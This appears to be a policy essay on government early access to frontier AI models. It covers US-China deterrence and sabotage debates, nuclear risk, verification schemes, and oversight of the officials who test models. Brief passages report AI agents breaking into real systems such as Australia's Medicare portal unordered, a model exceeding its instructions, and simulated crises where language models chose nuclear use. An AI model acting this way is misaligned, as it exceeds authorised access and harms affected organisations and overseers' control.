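A government that gets a model thirty days before the trusted partners would almost certainly not reduce a rival's chances from 0.6 to 0.3, because testing takes up much of the month and armed forces need far longer to change their equipment and plans. A rival government cares more about how far behind its own developers are. In July, leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

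Whether a lead of months is dangerous depends mostly on whether the weaker state expects to catch up. If it does, it can wait. But if it thinks AI will soon speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a permanent one, it has the motive Powell describes.

But a closing lead is also dangerous, because the leader becomes the declining state. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and will return to 0.5 when the rival catches up. Attacking now is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.46. An intelligence agency that used an early model to find flaws in a rival's networks would face a smaller version of this choice, since it might lose its access once the rival had a similar model and started patching.

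Secrecy makes these fears hard to settle. Chinese officials can read Executive Order 14409, so they know that the NSA may get models early, but they can't read the benchmark or the August framework. In December they could read that the NSA had reportedly held back several models and that American companies had found weaknesses in cryptography. After such reports, a cautious planner in Beijing would probably raise their estimate of American strength but have no good way to tell by how much.

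### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that fear of a rival's breakthrough could be stabilising. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, and that because every state knows this, every state has a reason to hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers.

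"Superintelligence Strategy" describes sabotage that can escalate. A state begins by spying on a rival's AI project. It might then use a hacker or an insider to corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or cooling of a data centre, and as a last resort bomb the building. The paper recommends that rivals make these steps clear to each other in advance. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and holding inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

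For the threat of attack to work, a government has to know who runs the most advanced projects and where their computers are. It also has to notice when a project approaches the danger point, early enough to act. The three authors worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human help and each generation speeds up the next. After an attack, the government has to be able to tell whether the attack worked. Advance access hardly helps with any of this, because it mostly comes from developers in the government's own country or in allied countries. The government has to learn about a rival's projects through espionage and estimates based on chips, buildings and published work.

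Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that such signs are a poor guide to progress, as the surprise over DeepSeek's efficient models suggested. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. More aggressive spying might reduce these mistakes, but the other side could see it as preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that a bid for superintelligence would need huge data centres and a large staff, which foreign intelligence services could watch, hack or recruit from.

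Researchers also disagree about where to draw the red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that states need a line whose crossing they can see in time to respond. Intelligence recursion is a bad candidate because it could happen inside a company, on computers that were already running, and perhaps quickly, so he would draw the line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is tolerable, as it was in nuclear deterrence. That is a fair point about threats in general, but vagueness is more dangerous when the threat is to attack first.

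*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, centers its criticism of MAIM on how it differs from Cold War deterrence, which rested on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would strike a rival, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, because of what the rival might be able to do later. The RAND researchers also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop the rival's AI work.

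Past attacks on nuclear programmes support that doubt. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) shows that Saddam Hussein put more effort into a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. An AI developer that lost a training run would probably hide the next one better, and copies of the weights might survive even if a building were destroyed. Supporters of sabotage can answer that a year's delay is valuable if it gives the two sides time to negotiate.

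It seems more likely that governments will be tempted to sabotage rivals than that the threat of sabotage will restrain everyone. Sabotage is much cheaper than war and easier to deny, so nuclear weapons offer less protection against it. But deterrence also requires the leading state to slow down. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) divides deterrence into three steps: the trailing state must expect to lose its power, it must be willing to act, and the leader must then back down. If each step had a 70% chance (an invented figure) once the previous one had happened, all three would happen about a third of the time.

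Trump has given little sign that he would back down. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in November, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term). But he also said that the two countries could work together on safeguards (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

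### Can early knowledge calm things down?

The "missile gap" is the best-known case of better information reducing a fear. In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies estimated in September 1961 that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The Kennedy administration then publicly announced American superiority. Some historians think this made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feel exposed and encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba a year later. The same information may therefore have reassured American leaders and alarmed Soviet ones.

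Tests of AI models could have a similarly lopsided effect. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind gave American officials a reason to be less anxious. Chinese officials have no equivalent. They can probably use the public versions of American models through accounts abroad, but not Mythos 5 or the unprotected versions that CAISI tests. Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so American officials can see Chinese capabilities much more clearly than Chinese officials can see American ones.

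Repairs help more directly, because a state that fixes its networks before a rival can attack them raises its own *p₂* and so has less reason to strike first. When American officials report a flaw in widely used software, the patch also makes China a little less vulnerable to a surprise attack. If China suspects that they are keeping a flaw secret instead, it has more reason to strike first. Because patching is slow, a month's warning can bring only part of the benefit of repairs.

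Early testing can also help officials recognise an accident. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, including Australia's Medicare portal, without any government ordering it. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the NSA. American officials who already knew from testing that the model sometimes exceeded its instructions could better explain what had happened, though this would help only if Chinese officials believed them.

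### Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

A nuclear power deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. If AI helped an enemy find hidden missiles or disable the systems that leaders use to order a launch, a government might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. That pressure would threaten strategic stability, the condition in which no state sees an advantage in attacking first or in racing to prepare an attack. Xi uses the phrase more broadly to describe relations in general, as in the "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability" quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

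Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND consulted nuclear and AI experts for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), and the experts disagreed about whether AI would be able to track mobile missiles reliably. But Geist and Lohn pointed out that a government might take dangerous precautions merely because it believed its rival could track its missiles.

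An attacker would need almost perfect results. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and each has a 95% chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others. On average, five would survive, and the attacker would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. With 20 launchers, that chance rises to 36%, so smaller arsenals are more vulnerable. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar conclusion in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), and add that submarines would remain very hard to track. Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is searching, for instance by producing better decoys.

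The calculation no longer holds if one flaw affects every launcher at once. A cyberattack on nuclear command systems could have that effect, so frontier models' cyber abilities matter more here than their skill with satellite images. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that military testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. This does not show that anyone could stop a nuclear launch, because command systems have backups and some isolated equipment. No published evaluation has tested an AI model against a realistic copy of a nuclear command system, and a government that ran such a test would presumably keep the result secret.

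An attack might also start by mistake. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) warned that many satellites and communication systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A hacker who breaks into one of these systems to spy looks much like a hacker preparing to disable it. Models that make intrusions easier could therefore produce more false alarms, even if no government wants to attack a nuclear force.

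AI could also influence the people who make decisions in a crisis. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of them. The crises were only games, and no government is known to let a language model make such decisions, so the figure is not a forecast, but it is a decent reason to distrust the models' advice in a real crisis.

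Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, volny.centrum.cz). Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

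It is unclear how much Xi agreed to. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent's wording would arguably allow a commander to approve a list of targets in ten seconds.

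On the day of that meeting, China, Russia and the United States also declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI and command systems. But Global Times called three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the other two countries.

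Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. He supports clear limits on military AI anyway, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### How could rivals check each other's claims?

The United States can't announce that it has no dangerous model and expect China to believe it, because a state with such a model would say the same. Researchers have therefore looked for claims about AI that an outsider can verify.

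In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. An inspector could later use that record to rerun small parts of the training and check that the results matched the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could train a model on a large hidden stock of chips.

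*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several approaches together would make cheating harder than using any one alone, but much of the technology has yet to be built or tested.

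These methods reveal much more about how a developer uses its chips than about what the resulting model can do. An inspector would have to test the model to learn its capabilities, and the owner could supply a weaker version or too small a computing budget. The owner also has good reasons to refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. A map of a data centre's cooling system, for example, would be very useful to a saboteur.

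Rivals could start with a less sensitive exercise, such as having American and Chinese testers each download the same open-weight model, run their own tests and compare the results. Neither side would need to reveal an unreleased model, and each would learn whether the other measures danger in a similar way. Both sides would have to leave out their most sensitive cyber tests.

Rival governments could also warn each other before releasing a model with unusually strong cyber abilities. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. A day's notice of a model would prevent some surprise but leave no time to fix vulnerable systems. A month's notice would help the rival's defenders more, but it would also give the rival's spies more time to gather intelligence on the model.

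### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, former American officials said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They may be right, but Chinese officials can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

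The first session took place in September during trade talks in New York, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced the session on 24 September and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders signed no formal AI agreement, and American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before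 the meeting (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent gave the fullest American description in a speech on 10 November, reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The two accounts overlap but differ in emphasis:

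| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | Prevent misunderstandings and compare ways of testing models before release | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A direct channel for warning each other of serious ones | A channel for communicating about AI-related incidents |
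| Military use | No major operation without a human involved | AI must stay under human control, with no military limits named |

Bessent's reference to testing comes closest to advance access. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices", which is much less than exchanging models or test scores. The exchange could still be useful if each government learned what the other considers a dangerous result.

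A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a warning can go unanswered or be delayed. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare break-in was slow to get through even in a friendly country.

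Competition over chips could also disrupt the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological lead. If that is the American aim, the commitment problem remains, because a channel for reporting accidents does not limit what the stronger side can do later.

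It is unclear whether the meeting due by November took place. Gilad Abiri's article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin proposed that the talks next cover developers' duties before release. On 24 November, it still carried a note that the meeting was set for that month. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the meeting had happened, so officials may have postponed it or held it quietly. Trump and Xi were expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

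## Who checks the officials who hold early access?

Officials with early access can judge a model in secret, influence who else gets it, use it before others can, and learn things that would move share prices. Congress, inspectors general, courts, access logs and disclosure laws each check some of these powers. In 2026 senators and private groups mostly used those checks to ask for information, which has produced few public results.

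| Power | Main checks | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Judging models in secret | Intelligence committees, inspectors general | Public letters from senators; classified oversight would be invisible |
| Choosing who else gets a model | Courts, Freedom of Information Act | Lawsuits over the June export controls and the unpublished framework |
| Using a model first | Access logs, inspectors general, Congress | Reported plans to keep logs; senators' questions about Pentagon use |
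| Holding market-sensitive knowledge | Insider-trading and ethics laws | Senior officials report their trades, but the lists of who saw which model are secret |

### What can Congress find out?

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Committee members can read classified material, so they could in principle see the NSA's benchmark and the list of models it has judged. But an administration could argue that testing a company's product is cyber defence rather than an intelligence activity. The Commerce and Treasury departments mostly answer to other committees.

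On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, what legal powers those officials rely on and how a company can challenge a decision (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). One of the five was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. He may not have known the answers, which would suggest that the classified channel was not working well, or he may have wanted them on the public record. The senators asked for a reply within 30 days, but it is unclear whether they got one.

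A letter has no legal force. A committee can issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually controls them. In June, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked its chairman to call Bessent and Lutnick to testify about AI policy. At the time, only industry experts were due to appear at that week's AI hearing, according to Nextgov's *Warren seeks admin leadership to testify on AI policy* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, some of the letter-writers may control subpoenas from January.

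Senators have also tried asking the companies. In March, Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI developers to ask which models each had supplied to the Pentagon and at what classification levels (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). This is a sensible approach when the department is reluctant to answer, but a company that wants military contracts has reason to say as little as possible.

Some Republicans have asked questions too, but not always to restrain officials. After several incidents with unreleased models, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Bessent in August, encouraging the administration to improve its visibility into such models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). That would extend early access and increase the power that needs checking. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House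 leaders to advance AI guardrails*, concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so it mainly examines a company's conduct.

### Could an inspector general investigate?

An inspector general is a watchdog inside an agency who reports to Congress and can demand the agency's records. The NSA, Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security each have one. The NSA's inspector general is probably the best placed to learn whether analysts used a test copy for something other than testing. However, the defence secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation by the NSA's inspector general on national security grounds, but must explain why to Congress within seven days.

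Trump has also made these jobs less secure. He fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice, but she did not reinstate them. A review of early access could well be classified, so one could have begun without the public knowing.

Unnamed sources say the August framework requires detailed access logs during the review. An investigator could use them to see who opened a model and when, but not what an official later told a friend at an investment fund. The logs also help only if someone outside the reviewing team reads them, and the administration has not published who may do so.

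### What if an official trades on a test result?

Anyone who knew on the morning of 12 June that Commerce was about to act against Fable 5 had valuable information. The five senators wrote that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so a bad test result or an unexpected restriction could now move their price too.

The STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal officials from using non-public information they get through their jobs for private profit. Senior officials must report share trades above $1,000 within 45 days, but many junior testers file no public reports. A journalist can see from a report that an official sold shares in an AI company, but not whether the official had just read an evaluation of the company's next model.

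Some leaks might also be harder to prosecute than others. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out fraud convictions over leaked plans for Medicare payments, because the government's regulatory plans were not "property" under the fraud laws in the case. A developer's confidential test scores look much more like property, so leaking them could be easier to prosecute as fraud than leaking the government's plan to restrict the model.

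### Are the courts fast enough?

The courts have provided the clearest evidence of a check working. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that her order covered both Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's measures.

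The judge ruled 27 days after Trump announced the ban, which is fast for a court. But the Fable 5 restrictions lasted only 18 days, and the government's access to a model under the June order lasts at most 30 days. The D.C. Circuit decided the parallel case in the government's favour 206 days after Hegseth signed the designation. Judges can punish an abuse and perhaps deter another, but they will rarely rule in time to keep a product launch from being disrupted.

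Export controls are particularly hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows, as Legion LegalTech did over the Fable 5 shutdown.

Informal pressure may leave a judge with nothing to review. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, they published no order. In their letter, the senators asked how the administration records changes that it tells developers to make, including informally and under threat of a penalty. A written record would be a modest improvement that would help inspectors general and Congress as much as the courts.

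### The dispute over the unpublished framework

The official said in August that an unclassified document need not be shared widely. The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. That argument is a good reason to withhold the benchmark, but it hardly justifies withholding rules on confidentiality or deadlines. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) found it unclear whether officials were worried about security or did not want input from outside experts.

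In a letter on 9 September, a group of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but argued that a government with first access to a model can also restrict everyone else's access, so the public should know the standards it applies. They added that Congress needs the text to write a law on the subject.

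On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of participants and the criteria for getting a model early. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explicitly excludes the classified benchmark and thresholds, which removes the government's best argument for refusing.

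The group sued shortly before the end of the 20 working days that agencies normally have to answer a request, so its claim of urgency matters a great deal. It argued that officials apply the framework afresh to each new model, so the information could be out of date within weeks. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the agencies could black out commercial secrets and internal deliberations.

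Smaller developers complain, more practically, that their largest competitors know the rules and they don't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out. However, Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended the August briefing, and a White House official told Politico that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than the three that reviewed the draft. Still, a company that hasn't seen the terms has trouble deciding whether to opt in, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out.

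Some open-weight developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Others think companies outside the framework could benefit because they face fewer obstacles. It is too early to know which effect is larger, but the complaint about not seeing the rules is convincing either way.

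Agencies routinely ask companies to comment on rules that will affect them, and there is nothing improper about it. For binding rules, though, they usually publish the draft and the comments. Here outsiders can't see what the three companies asked for or whether they got it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry's influence on the text.

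### How might favouritism work?

An official could favour a company by putting it on the partner list, delaying its competitor, or giving it details of the competitor's model. Favouritism in the partner list is the hardest to spot because a favoured company may also be a reasonable choice. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access by August under unpublished criteria, and calls this an industrial policy without accountability.

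The published criticisms mostly describe what could happen and do not document a corrupt choice of partner. The Anthropic case makes the risk more believable because a judge found that officials had used another power to punish the company for its public criticism. It does not show that anyone has used early access this way.

### Why is CAISI easy to overrule?

CAISI, a civilian body with its own test results, could be a partial check on the NSA. But commerce secretaries, not Congress, set it up inside NIST, and a secretary can rename, redirect or close it without a vote. Its director has no fixed term in law, and the administration removed one director after four days.

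In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Budd's office responded in a letter that open findings help the whole research community, and asked that CAISI keep publishing where possible. Budd is a Republican and praised the NSA's expertise in the same letter, so this was not a partisan attack on the June order.

CAISI continued to publish, releasing assessments of two Chinese models in July and another in September. The reported instruction may have been narrower than it sounded, or officials may have relaxed it. They may also be willing to let CAISI publish the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones. The three reports fit that last explanation but do not prove it.

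A statute could give CAISI a defined mission, a budget line and a duty to publish, and require the president to give reasons for removing its director. An administration would then have to break or change the law to stop CAISI from publishing. CAISI still would not be fully independent, because Congress could cut its budget and presidents have been winning more control over agency heads in court.

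### The task force and the Accord

Trump announced his Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

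The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm of overregulation. Its reported charter also proposes examining whether developers should have to tell the government about security breaches. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the 120 days began when the task force adopted the charter on 15 October. That would make the report due on 12 February 2027 instead of about 1 February.

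At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a separate study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject probably means developers' control of their models, though it could include officials' accountability.

The task force may improve coordination, but it is badly placed to check early access. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment against it, and Hegseth signed the designation. The report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and neither has promised to publish it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

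The White House Accord, signed on 29 September, deals with companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a company board committee to oversee both. The text says only that turning these voluntary commitments into law may make sense "over time".

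On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for the controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to set minimum standards by 31 January and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to CNA (2026).

None of this covers what the government does with a model. The auditor works for the company, examines the company's controls and reports to its board. If an NSA analyst used a test copy of an unreleased model to break into a foreign network, the auditor could perhaps confirm that the developer sent the copy securely, but would have no right to enter the NSA's systems or read its logs. The developer may know no more than the auditor. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what Pentagon users type.

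### How do the reform proposals compare?

| Mechanism | What it would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | Mistakes in the secret benchmark | The Pentagon would choose them |
| Published partner criteria | Favouritism | Officials could still choose among qualified applicants |
| Reports to Congress and yearly statistics | Long or frequent restrictions | Totals can hide one bad decision |
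| Written reasons, appeal and judicial review | Wrong or arbitrary decisions | Too slow for many launches |
| A statute for CAISI | Political pressure on testers | Does not reach the NSA |

The first two are the Federation of American Scientists proposals described earlier. De Mooy gives most of the detail on the next two. She accepts that it is reasonable to review strong models before release, and focuses on procedure. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different government authority.

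If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model. Developers can already do that legally because the scheme is voluntary, but a written default would matter to a company that is afraid to release a model without explicit approval. Officials short of time might impose restrictions just to prevent a release by default, so her requirement that they give reasons is important.

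De Mooy also wants yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. She points out that export rules have long included public technical thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. This is a good precedent for publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, but it is less helpful for publishing the exact threshold, because measurements of a model's hacking ability, unlike those of key length, depend on how the tester draws it out.

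Courts can review government decisions that rest on secret evidence. Under the supply-chain law that Anthropic challenged in the D.C. Circuit, cases go directly to that court, and the government can show classified material to the judges privately. A similar process for model restrictions would need to be much faster, perhaps with a first ruling within two weeks.

These proposals do little to stop officials from using a model before others can or trading on what they learn. Requiring agencies to separate test copies from operational systems, and an inspector general to check the logs, would address early use. The simplest fix for trading is to bar anyone on the access list from buying or selling shares in AI companies and their main suppliers. Neither rule would require publishing anything secret.

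Members of Congress have put forward several bills:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal system. Trahan, one of its sponsors, says the work "belongs in a civilian agency". Congress was considering it in late October.
- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act** would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. It was still a proposal in August.
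- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees after a report of a serious incident. It was also still a proposal in August.
- **Two 2024 bills** would have given the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, a legal basis. They were the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Both got through committee but lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

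The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Lawyers and commentators describe the first two bills as mainly placing duties on developers. The third requires officials to inform Congress about incidents, but not about their own use of early models.

### Do Britain and the EU do better?

UK AISI has no statute of its own either. It is part of DSIT, whose ministers answer to Parliament. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can question those ministers and the institute's staff, and the National Audit Office can examine how DSIT spends its money.

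Parliament has got some real answers this way, including the director's letter about Mythos 5.1. American officials have been less forthcoming about which unreleased models the NSA holds. Even in Britain, though, MPs had no easy way to make the AI minister answer when he declined to tell one of them which models UK AISI had received. UK AISI's publications probably help as much as the formal powers, since MPs can ask about an incident only if they know it happened.

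GCHQ answers to a different body, the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. The prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of the committee's published reports. If UK AISI passed a model to GCHQ, no single committee would naturally oversee both AISI's testing of the model and GCHQ's use of it in operations.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the European Parliament can question the commissioner in charge and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The European Court of Auditors checks spending, and the Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration. Developers have stronger protection than in the United States, because the AI Act gives them a right to be heard and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

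The Commission also has no spy agency or army of its own, so it has less reason to want a model for itself and avoids much of the NSA's conflict of interest. But its testers have not yet announced an evaluation under their new powers, so nobody knows how well these checks would work if one were disputed.
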